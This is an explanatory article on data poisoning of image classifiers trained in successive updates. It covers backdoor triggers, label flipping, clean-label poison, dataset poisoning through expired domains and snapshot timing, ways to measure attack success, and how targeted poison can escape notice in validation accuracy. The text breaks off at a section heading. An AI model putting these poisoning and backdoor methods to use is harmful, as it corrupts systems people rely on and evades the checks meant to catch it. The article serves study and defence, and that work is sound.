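# Data poisoning of incrementally trained image classifiers: how injected samples change test error and attack success over successive updates

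## What does it mean to poison a classifier that is trained in increments?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data used to train a machine-learning model. An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture one label from a list, such as a digit, an animal or a kind of tumour. Most poisoning research treats training as a single event, in which the classifier learns from one dataset that an attacker has corrupted. But a classifier can also be trained further after its release, on each new batch of labelled pictures. An attacker with access to those batches has more than one chance to do harm, and each batch changes a classifier that earlier batches have already altered.

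### How incremental training works

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes a small group of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from their labels. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. This update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on that group of images and η for the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with the next group. This method, called gradient descent, does not check whether labels are correct, so a mislabelled image changes the weights by the same rule as a correctly labelled one.

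When new images arrive, the owner of a classifier can retrain it from scratch, with fresh weights and all the old and new data, or keep the current weights and take further gradient steps on the new images, perhaps with a few old ones mixed in. The second method is called incremental, continual or lifelong learning. It takes far less computation, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners still tend to retrain the whole network periodically, because training on the new data alone works badly. An owner who retrains from scratch can remove a poisoned image's influence by deleting the image before the next retraining, but if the classifier is trained incrementally, deleting the image doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the weights.

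An update round is a step in which the classifier trains further on newly arrived data. Different papers call it a batch, a task, an experience or an iteration.

Update rounds come in two main kinds. In the first, the classifier receives new images of classes it already knows, so the list of labels stays fixed. For example, a classifier that learned traffic signs in summer might receive pictures of the same signs under snow. Researchers call this domain-incremental learning when the look of the images changes, as it does here. In the second kind, the update adds new classes. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a cancer-detection system that has to learn new types of cancer as medical research identifies them. Some papers, such as *Continual Facial Expression Recognition* (2023), abbreviate the two kinds to NI (new instances) and NC (new classes).

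Three small public datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 also contains 60,000 colour photographs of that size, but it has 100 classes with only 600 images each.

To imitate a growing list of classes, researchers divide the classes of such a dataset among successive updates. Split MNIST, for instance, presents the digits in five update rounds of two digits each. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes settings by what the classifier must do at test time. In task-incremental learning, the classifier is told which round the test image belongs to, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 0 and 1. In class-incremental learning, it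 receives the image alone and must choose among all ten digits. This is much harder because it has to tell a 3 from an 8, for example, without ever having trained on both in the same round.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Training a network only on new data causes catastrophic forgetting, in which accuracy on earlier data falls, often fast and almost completely. The gradient steps lower the loss on the new images without accounting for the old ones, so they move the weights away from the values that worked before. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found this forgetting, contrary to a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would largely cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. The same network can learn both sets of data when training interleaves them, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

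Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. Increasing one usually reduces the other. For example, freezing all the weights would prevent any forgetting, but it would also prevent any new learning.

Replay is probably the most widely used remedy. The learner stores some old images, or generates imitations of them, and mixes them into each new round of training. A well-known example is iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2017. It trains on the new images together with a fixed-size store of representative old ones, called exemplars. An extra loss term, known as distillation, keeps the network's outputs for old classes close to what they were before the update. iCaRL assigns each test image to the class whose exemplars have the nearest average in the network's internal representation.

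Regularisation-based learners instead penalise changes to the network's weights or outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC; Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) adds the term (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss on the new data, where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the previous round, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight therefore adds more to the loss if the old tasks depend on it more. Learning without forgetting (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2017) passes the new images through the old network, records the outputs, and penalises the updated network for deviating from them, so it needs no stored images. EWC and similar methods do reasonably well in task-incremental settings but often perform poorly in class-incremental ones.

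All of these methods are designed to reduce forgetting, and none of them checks whether the data has been poisoned. EWC keeps the weights close to their values after the previous round, including any shift that poison caused. A replay store can save poisoned images and reuse them for training in later rounds. The design of these methods makes both effects possible, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur in practice and how severe they are.

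### One bad digit

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed soon after. For images, a natural starting point is *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs on a fixed set of 100 images to tell apart two MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, and asked how much harm one additional training image could do.

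The attacker in Biggio and colleagues' experiment takes an ordinary 7 and labels it a 1. The attacker then computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the SVM's loss on 500 held-out digits, changes the pixels in the direction that raises that loss, retrains the SVM, and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the image's pixels. The lower stroke of the 7 gradually straightens until it resembles a 1. In the runs that Biggio and colleagues displayed, this single image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the mislabelled digit before its pixels were changed, so the rise comes from the pixel changes. When they injected more images, the error rose steadily with the poisoned share of the training data, although results varied a lot between runs because the training and validation sets were so small.

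One image among a hundred is a large share by later standards, and the attacker had other advantages too. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, and could choose the injected image's label, which isn't possible where trusted people do the labelling. They updated SVMs incrementally only to speed up the attacker's calculations, while the victim trained its classifier just once.

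### What attackers want, touch and know

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) groups such assumptions under the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and other surveys divide the subject similarly.

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, is meant to raise overall error until the classifier is useless, as in the SVM attack. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors only on particular inputs or classes, so that most users notice nothing. A backdoor attack trains the classifier to give the attacker's label to any image that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and to label other images normally. According to NIST, Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor attack, BadNets, in 2017. They pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed those images' labels to the class they wanted, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

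Incremental training makes the distinction between indiscriminate and targeted attacks slightly less clear. If an attacker makes a ten-class classifier mislabel every test image from two classes it learned earlier, the attack is targeted because the errors fall on chosen classes. But if the classes are equally large, overall test error can also rise by as much as 20 percentage points.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks by what the attacker alters. The crudest form is label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels but not images. NIST notes that degrading a whole classifier this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can change only the pixels because someone else assigns the labels, and each poisoned image still appears to match its label. Other attackers, including those in BadNets,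 can alter both images and labels or add samples of their own.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the weights, the training method and the data, and can compute the most damaging sample directly. A black-box attacker, who knows none of these, usually trains a substitute model on similar data and crafts poison against it, hoping that the poison transfers to the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's architecture. Biggio and Roli point out that no attacker is wholly ignorant, since someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

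### What a sequence of updates adds

An attacker poisoning a fixed dataset chooses the samples once, but one poisoning a stream can query the classifier after a round, see what the last batch of poison achieved, and design the next batch accordingly. Kluss and Bunzel point out that every learning iteration (their term for an update round) offers an attack surface, and that an attacker who knows what data is coming can also target classes the network has not yet been trained on. Earlier attacks on continual learners mostly tried to reintroduce forgetting, which attacks stability, whereas theirs targets plasticity.

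*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) formalizes repeated poisoning. It assumes a strong adversary who knows the current weights and dataset, and it describes attacks by their frequency, size and pattern. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed proportion of all tasks (here, update rounds) and infrequent if it poisons only a limited number, however long the stream runs. Size is the budget for altering the data in any one poisoned round. Pattern is whether the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds scatter around the true values. The knowledge this adversary needs is hard to obtain in practice. Every update changes the weights, so a white-box attacker needs continuing access, and a copy of the network stolen at round 3 is out of date by round 6.

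When a classifier is trained in increments, a quoted poison rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per batch or cumulative, because the two can differ greatly when batches are small. Suppose a classifier has trained on 50,000 images and now receives 500 more, 100 of them poisoned. The per-batch poison rate is 20%, but the cumulative rate, over all the images used so far, is about 0.2%. In a full retraining, those 100 images would be mixed with more than 50,000 others, whereas in an incremental update without replay they make up a fifth of the training data. If the same thing happens in ten successive batches, the cumulative rate is still below 2%.

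Training in increments can also work against the attacker, because later clean rounds may overwrite the effect of poison just as they overwrite what the classifier learned from clean data. An incrementally trained classifier loses accuracy on old classes even without an attack, so a rise in test error alone neither reveals an attack nor measures its effect. A fair comparison uses a poisoned run and a clean run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The error gap is the difference between the two runs' errors on unaltered test images at the same update round.

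### How poison could reach a real classifier

Kluss and Bunzel list several possible attackers: a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, an outside contractor who handles the training, or someone who knows what the classifier is for and supplies manipulated data for future training rounds. The last of these does not need to break in. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a similar attacker, a malicious user who gradually degrades a system that learns from feedback by repeatedly giving it wrong feedback.

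*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that outsiders can get images into a training set. Large image collections often circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The buyer can change the images but not the captions that serve as labels. The paper also shows that an attacker can poison datasets built from periodic snapshots of publicly editable content, such as Wikipedia, by predicting the schedule and inserting material just before a snapshot, so that moderators remove it too late. A classifier with a predictable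 update schedule could face the same problem. Six of the ten datasets studied in the paper have since adopted its recommended integrity checks, which let a downloader confirm that a file has not changed since the dataset's maintainers saw it.

That work showed that an attack was possible, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Poisoning has happened elsewhere, and the incidents that NIST lists all involve systems that kept learning after release. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National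 Security Studies, presents four prominent cases: Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION data, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

Neither list includes an attack on a deployed image classifier, and there seems to be no public incident of that kind, whether the classifier was trained in increments or all at once. NIST's general explanation is that poisoning requires some control over the training process, which is hard to obtain. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a good targeted or backdoor attack barely changes ordinary accuracy.

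## How are test error and attack success measured across updates?

An experimenter tracks the error gap by testing the clean and poisoned runs after every update round on one fixed set of unaltered images that neither classifier has trained on. The gap after round t is P(t) − C(t), where P(t) is the poisoned run's error and C(t) is the clean run's. The two runs normally share a random seed so that random choices during training are the same in both.

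Subtracting the error of an unpoisoned baseline removes changes that would occur without an attack. For instance, more images of familiar classes usually lower error, while new classes usually raise it, partly because there are more labels to confuse. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) score indiscriminate attacks the same way in their paper on *MetaPoison*, a method for crafting clean-label poison.

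If the attacker adds images to a batch, the poisoned run is harder to compare with the clean run because it also gets more training. If the added images all carry one label, the balance between classes shifts too. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) avoided both effects by having each poisoned image replace a clean image from the class whose label it carried, so every class kept its size.

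A shared seed doesn't guarantee identical runs, because common training software is not fully deterministic. Kluss and Bunzel used a fixed seed only to keep the classes in order. They ran each attack ten times, ran the same training ten times without it, and compared the averages. This comparison is less precise than a matched pair because the difference also includes ordinary variation between runs. Training two clean runs with the same seed shows how much results differ without poison. If the gap between poisoned and clean runs is no larger than that, it is weak evidence that the poison had any effect.

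### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a ten-class classifier has trained on 56,000 images and then receives four batches of 1,000. An attacker poisons 5% of each batch. The experimenter tests the classifier on 1,000 unaltered images, 100 from each class.

| Update round | Clean-run error | Poisoned-run error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |
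| 2 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 8.7% | 12.5% | 3.8 points |

The poisoned run's error rises by 2.5 points between rounds 1 and 4, but this understates the damage, which is 3.8 points because the clean run's error falls by 1.3 points over the same period. By round 2, the poisoned run's error has risen by only 0.2 points, but it is already 0.7 points higher than the clean run's.

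A gap of 0.7 points on 1,000 test images is a difference of seven images. Since both classifiers are tested on the same images, only the ones on which they disagree affect the gap. If the poisoned classifier gets 27 images wrong that the clean one gets right, and the reverse happens on 20, the gap is 7 images with a standard error of about √(27 + 20), or 6.9 images. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. By round 4 the gap is 38 images, and the standard error would be below 15 even if the two classifiers had no mistakes in common. These standard errors cover only the random selection of test images, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

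### Which poison rate?

In the invented example, the attacker injects 50 samples per batch, or 200 in all. The per-batch poison rate is 5%, but the cumulative rate is 0.33% because the classifier has trained on 60,000 images by the end.

Cumulative rates can differ in what they count. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then poisoned every image for two more. They divide the poisoned epochs by all the epochs:

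100% × 2 / (40 + 2) ≈ 4.76%

This formula counts an image again each time the network trains on it. The rate would be far higher if it counted each distinct image only once, because every training image appears in poisoned form during two full passes at 100%. The same ambiguity arises with replay, where one stored poisoned image can be reused in many rounds.

Other papers measure the poisoning rate within a class. Truong and colleagues' standard "poison-rate" of 10% means they replaced 10% of the images in the attacker's target class, which was roughly 2% of all training images in their five-class flower dataset. In some experiments in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker corrupts every image in five of the ten classes that arrive in one round, which is half of the incoming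 batch but only 5% of CIFAR-100.

### Two meanings of "poisoned test error"

In a paper, "poisoned test error" may mean the poisoned classifier's error on ordinary images or its error on images that carry a trigger. An effective backdoor barely changes error on ordinary images but pushes error on triggered images towards 100%, so a reader who confuses the two will draw the opposite conclusion about whether the attack worked.

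Papers use similar names for different measures, which makes their results easy to misread. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, use "poison test accuracy" for the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, so a high value means the attack worked. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which concerns text models, uses "poisoned accuracy" for the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label, so a high value means the attack failed. The meaning of "clean accuracy" also varies. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, use it to describe how a model behaves on clean samples. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) uses it only for a clean model and calls the backdoored model's result on the same images "test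 accuracy".

### Attack success rate

For a backdoor, the usual measure is the share of triggered test images that the classifier gives the attacker's label. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines it as

ASR = (number of images x in D with f(T(x)) = y) / (number of images in D)

where f is the classifier, T adds the trigger, y is the attacker's label and D contains only images whose true class is not y. The restriction on D matters because the attacker wants to change predictions, as Truong and colleagues point out, and a picture of a cat that the classifier calls a cat is no achievement for an attacker whose target label is "cat". With ten equal classes, leaving the cats in would give even a perfect, unpoisoned classifier an ASR of 10%.

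ASR is also narrower than error on triggered images. If the trigger makes the classifier label a truck "ship" when the attacker wanted "deer", the image counts as an error but not as a success.

An unpoisoned classifier will still put some triggered images in the target class, either through ordinary confusion or because the trigger hides an important part of the image. Dey and Islam measured this baseline rate on CIFAR-10 for attacks that start from a single class. Their clean model labelled 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 7% would therefore reflect a small but real effect of poisoning for trucks and almost none for dogs. For text classifiers, *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications credited to some stealthy attacks, and proposed reporting the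 difference between the poisoned and clean models' ASR on the same triggered inputs.

In the invented example, the test set contains 900 images from outside the target class. If the poison plants a backdoor and the model assigns the attacker's label to 810 of these images when the trigger is added, the raw attack success rate is 90%. The model from the clean run assigns that label to 18 of the same triggered images, or 2%, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 88 percentage points.

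The floor can change from round to round, so the clean run needs its own triggered test each time. The problem is probably worst in class-incremental learning. A network that has just trained on two new classes and forgotten most of the old ones tends to assign one of the two new labels to nearly every image. If the attacker's target is one of those labels, even a clean classifier could show a very high "attack success rate". The set D also grows as classes arrive, which can change the average rate even if the classifier labels every old image as before. Keeping the same images in D throughout, or reporting the rate separately for each class, avoids that.

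Some targeted attacks use no trigger. The attacker picks a test image, leaves it unaltered, and poisons the training data so that the classifier will mislabel it. A single classifier gives only one success or failure for that image, so the rate has to come from repeated attempts. Huang and colleagues chose ten photographs of birds, crafted a separate set of poisoned dog pictures for each, and trained six networks per set with different seeds. ASR is the share of these 60 attempts in which the network labeled the bird a dog. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the rate was 72% for the ResNet20 network design.

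In another experiment, Huang and colleagues poisoned images from the target's own class to stop the classifier from recognising the target. They counted any wrong label as a success and reported rates of 95% and 100%. These figures are not comparable with the 72%, for which only "dog", one of the nine possible wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image, counted as a success.

### Drops in accuracy

An indiscriminate attack has no target label, so its success is naturally measured by lost accuracy. The error gap measures this loss as the clean run's accuracy minus the poisoned run's accuracy at the same round. Other papers subtract accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it. This is easier because it needs only one run, but it also counts any change that clean training would have caused.

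The change in accuracy can be measured over as little as one gradient step. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, one step on an ordinary poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%, a drop of 11.3 points. After a preparatory phase of poisoning, one step reduced it from 82.09% to 27.66%, a drop of 54.4 points. The single-step drop indicates how much accuracy is lost before anyone monitoring it can intervene, but it excludes any lost during the preparatory phase.

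### Accuracy on each group of classes

When classes arrive in stages, an overall error rate does not show which classes the classifier got worse at recognizing. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced a table that tracks accuracy separately for each task (here, the classes that arrive in one round). Each task has its own test set, and the classifier is tested on all of them after every round. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after round i, so each row lists the accuracy on every task after one round, and each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over the rounds. The diagonal entry R(j, j) is the accuracy on task j immediately after the classifier learned it.

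If there are T rounds, average accuracy at the end is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T, j), for j from 1 to T

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the classifier first learned them:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j from 1 to T − 1

A negative value means that later learning harmed earlier learning. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this ignores everything between the first and last measurements. They define forgetting of task j after round k as the best accuracy on that task in any earlier round minus the current accuracy:

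F(k, j) = max R(l, j) − R(k, j), over rounds l before k

In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four successive rounds. Backward transfer for that task is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The two differ in size because accuracy on the first task rose in the second round before falling in later rounds. Both measures are still in use. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports average forgetting and backward transfer, with the sign of backward transfer reversed so that a lower number is better.

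Poisoning research needs two such tables, one for the clean run and one for the poisoned run. Subtracting the poisoned table from the clean one, entry by entry, separates the kinds of harm. If the attacker poisons only round 3, rows 1 and 2 should be identical in both tables, and any difference there suggests that the runs were poorly matched. In row 3, a loss on tasks 1 and 2 is damage to stability, and a loss on task 3 is damage to the poisoned task itself. From row 4 onwards, a loss on the diagonal means the classifier is worse at learning clean new classes, so the poison has reduced its plasticity.

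Forgetting scores alone can mislead. Suppose a clean run learns a class to 90% accuracy and later falls to 60%, while a poisoned run reaches only 40% and falls to 35%. Forgetting is 30 points in the clean run and 5 in the poisoned one, so by this measure the attack seems to have helped. Kluss and Bunzel reported a similar result, with average forgetting below zero in one of their attacks even though accuracy on the poisoned classes fell by up to 70%. Chaudhry and colleagues' other measure, intransigence, captures failure to learn. It is calculated by subtracting the incremental learner's accuracy on a new task from that of a reference model trained on all the data so far. For poisoning, the clean incremental run is a better reference, because the usual intransigence score also includes the accuracy normally lost by learning in stages.

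### Where the measurements mislead

Pawlak and colleagues observe that most work on poisoning continual learners reports accuracy just after the poisoned round. Testing only at that point misses any damage to classes that arrive later. It can also exaggerate the threat from backdoors, since Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that ordinary backdoors planted in the first task stopped working after two or three more tasks. Researchers therefore need to measure both test error and ASR after every round.

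Measured error also depends on which images are used for testing. A defender often has no separate clean data and sets aside part of each incoming batch for validation. If the batch contains poison, so does the validation set, and Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on it could look reasonable while accuracy on clean test images had fallen. Experimenters can avoid this because they have clean copies of the data, but the defender in their scenario could not have seen the error gap they publish.

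Overall test error can hide severe damage to one class. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes and loses one completely, overall error rises by at most one percentage point. Total accuracy can even rise after an attack. Pawlak and colleagues taught a network the classes of CIFAR-10 in five pairs, using EWC to limit forgetting, and corrupted all the images of the third pair. At the end of training, accuracy on that pair was 4.2%, compared with 20.0% in the clean run. Total accuracy was 18.6%, slightly above the clean run's 18.2%, because the network did better on the other pairs. Anyone who looked only at total accuracy would have concluded that the attack did nothing, though the example is extreme because EWC performed badly there even without poison.

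The reliability of a measured success rate also depends on the number of seeds. Huang and colleagues trained 300 networks on the same set of 500 poisoned dog pictures, all aimed at one bird, and about half of the networks classified the bird as a dog. A single run would have given a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Even with six runs and a true rate of 50%, there is about a 22% chance of seeing at most one success or at least five. The choice of target adds more variation, since success rates differed widely among the 20 aeroplane photographs that they attacked with poisoned frog pictures. For an error gap, it is best to compute the gap separately for each matched pair of runs and report both the average and the spread.

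### A targeted attack that validation accuracy did not show

Huang and colleagues' training curves are an early demonstration that a poisoning attack can succeed without visibly changing test error. They trained ResNet20 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with none, 0.5% or 5% of the images poisoned, using 72 seeds at each level. The poison images were subtly altered, correctly labelled dogs, intended to make the network classify one particular bird as a dog. The validation accuracy curves for the three groups were indistinguishable throughout training and levelled off at about 80%.

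The researchers also tracked a loss on the target bird, which is negative when the network labels it a dog and positive otherwise. All the networks started at about the same level and then separated into three bands. Without poison, the loss climbed to around 12. With 0.5% poison, it stayed near zero, and only some networks mislabeled the bird. With 5%, it fell to around −6, and almost all of them did. A defender couldn't compute this loss without knowing which bird the attacker had chosen.

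Validation accuracy did not reveal the attack because one additional mistake among 10,000 test images raises error by only 0.01 percentage points. In related experiments, however, accuracy dropped visibly once poison made up 10% of the training data. These networks trained on one fixed dataset for 200 epochs, so the curves show how poison acts within a single training run, not across updates. Even so, the effect built up gradually. In a separate test with poisoned frogs and a target aeroplane, two gradient steps on the poison moved the network towards the wrong label but, on average, not far enough to change its prediction, which changed only after many such steps.

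## How do small shifts from poisoned batches add up?

Each gradient step changes a classifier's weights only slightly, so one poisoned batch usually does little damage. Whether the damage grows depends on how far each step moves the weights in a harmful direction, and on how much of that movement later steps undo.

### One poisoned step

Let g be the average gradient over a batch and h the gradient of the loss on clean test images, both calculated at the current weights. The step changes the weights by −ηg. Over a short distance the test loss behaves almost like a straight line, so it changes by about

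−η h·g

A batch lowers the test loss if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the test gradient, which makes the inner product h·g positive. It raises the test loss if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes h·g negative. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this expansion to estimate how a training example affects the loss on a test example. The expansion ignores terms of order η², so it becomes unreliable when the steps are large.

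If a share p of the batch is poison, g is a weighted average of the clean gradient g_c and the poison gradient g_p, and the test loss changes by about

−η [(1 − p) h·g_c + p h·g_p]

How much poisoned samples shift an update depends on their share of the batch, p, and on the length and direction of their gradients. Suppose the poison gradient points exactly opposite to the clean one and is k times as long. The test loss then rises only if pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k). With gradients of equal length, the attacker needs more than half the batch, but if the poison gradients are nine times as long, anything over 10% is enough. Below that threshold, the test loss still falls, but by less than in a clean run, so a gap opens between the two runs.

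Poison gradients tend to be long. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured them on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They overlaid coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to the training data. The poison gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed against them. The difference in length was larger when they updated a network that had already learned the clean images, because clean images then produce short gradients. An incrementally trained classifier is in this position whenever it receives more images of familiar classes.

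By contrast, when Hong and colleagues added a backdoor trigger (a white square) to 1% of the images and labelled them "coat", the poison gradients were large at first but shrank as the network learned the trigger. By the end of retraining they hardly conflicted with the clean gradients, so a backdoor can stop changing the weights once the network has learned it.

The direction of a poisoned gradient matters as well as its length. Hong and colleagues capped the length of every gradient while training a linear classifier with poison equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poison was random label flips, the cap reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but it didn't help against a stronger attack that optimised its poison. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who can read the model's gradients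 but can change only labels. In each batch, this attacker flips the labels that turn the batch gradient furthest from its clean direction. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, flips chosen this way generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips.

The first-order effect of a poisoned step disappears at a minimum of the test loss, where h is zero. The step still moves the weights to a point where h is not zero, so the next step in the same direction raises the loss more. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a related result for fully trained models. Near a well-behaved minimum, a small poison rate ε shifts the final weights in proportion to ε but raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε², so halving the rate cuts the damage to a quarter. If training stops before the model reaches the minimum, poisoning can also cause damage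 proportional to ε. In the paper's experiments, which compared matched clean and poisoned language models, the damage followed a power of ε that was not a whole number and that changed during training.

### Many steps in a linear model

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) provides a model simple enough to follow over any number of steps. A "teacher" function supplies the clean labels, a "student" learns from them, and an attacker tries to make the student learn a target function instead. In the simplest version, the teacher, student and target are all linear, so the output of each for an image x, described by D numbers, is w·x/√D, where w is its own set of weights. The student first trains on clean data until it matches the teacher. From then on, the attacker moves every label in each batch a fraction *a* of the way from its clean value to its target value.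 The student takes one gradient step on the squared error for each batch, so an update round here is a single step.

Margiotta and colleagues track the student by its relative distance d from the clean solution. This is the square root of the student's expected squared error on clean labels divided by the target function's. At d = 0 the student reproduces the clean labels, and at d = 1 it is as wrong as the attacker's target. If the batches are very large, their update rule moves the student along the straight line from the clean solution to the target, and d obeys

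d(t + 1) = d(t) + r(a − d(t)), where r = η/D

Starting from d(0) = 0, this gives

d(t) = a(1 − (1 − r)^t)

Each update closes a fraction r of the remaining distance between d and a. The first few shifts therefore add up almost in full, but later ones add less and less, and d levels off at a. By then the student's outputs match the shifted labels on average, so further poisoned batches don't move it. The learning rate affects how quickly d approaches a, but not where it levels off.

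The attacker can also use a different shift in each batch. A batch with shift a_s adds r·a_s to the displacement when it arrives, and every later update, clean or poisoned, multiplies that contribution by 1 − r. The current displacement is the sum of these contributions, so recent batches have the most weight.

Real class labels can't move part of the way from "cat" to "dog", but in this model, replacing a random share a of the labels has the same average effect on a large batch as moving all of them by a fraction a. A shift of 0.6 can therefore also be read as a per-batch poison rate of 60%.

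### Reversed labels: a worked example

Suppose the student tells two classes apart by the sign of its output, and the attacker's target reverses every label. The student's output for any image is then 1 − 2d times the clean output. With a = 0.6 and r = 0.02, a value Margiotta and colleagues used in many of their simulations, the recursion gives the following results.

| Poisoned updates | Relative distance d | Output where the clean output is 1 | Clean test error |
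|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.381 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 88 | 0.499 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 89 | 0.501 | −0.001 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.589 | −0.18 | 100% |

The weights drift steadily from the first poisoned batch, but test error stays at zero for 88 updates and then jumps to 100%. This is because test error depends only on the sign of each output, and no sign changes until d passes 0.5. The 89th update moves d by only 0.002, about a sixth as far as the first, so the jump doesn't come from an unusually harmful batch. Since the clean run stays at d = 0, the error gap follows the same pattern.

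Poisoning shows up in the loss before it shows up in the error rate. The student's squared error on clean labels is proportional to d², so by update 50 it has reached about 15% of the target function's error, while every prediction is still correct. Halder and colleagues found the same quadratic growth near a clean minimum.

If a is 0.5 or less, the predictions never flip, because d can't pass 0.5. They flip slowly when a is just above 0.5, taking 195 updates at a = 0.51 compared with 35 at a = 1. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

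Suppose the attack lasts several hundred updates, until d has nearly reached 0.6, and clean data then return. Each clean update multiplies d by 0.98, and at the tenth, d falls to 0.49 and accuracy returns to 100%. By then, the weights have moved less than a fifth of the way back to the clean solution. If the attacker resumed at that point, only five poisoned updates would reverse the predictions again. Reducing d to a tenth of its peak takes 114 clean updates.

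The error jumps suddenly here because the target is the exact opposite of the clean function, so every image reaches the boundary at the same moment. In a real classifier, some images lie much closer to the boundary than others, so error would probably rise over a range of updates. The number of rounds before predictions flip also depends on how an update round is defined. If a round consisted of 50 gradient steps on fresh poisoned batches, d would cover 64% of the distance to its limit in the first round, and the predictions would flip during the second.

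### When larger shifts cost more

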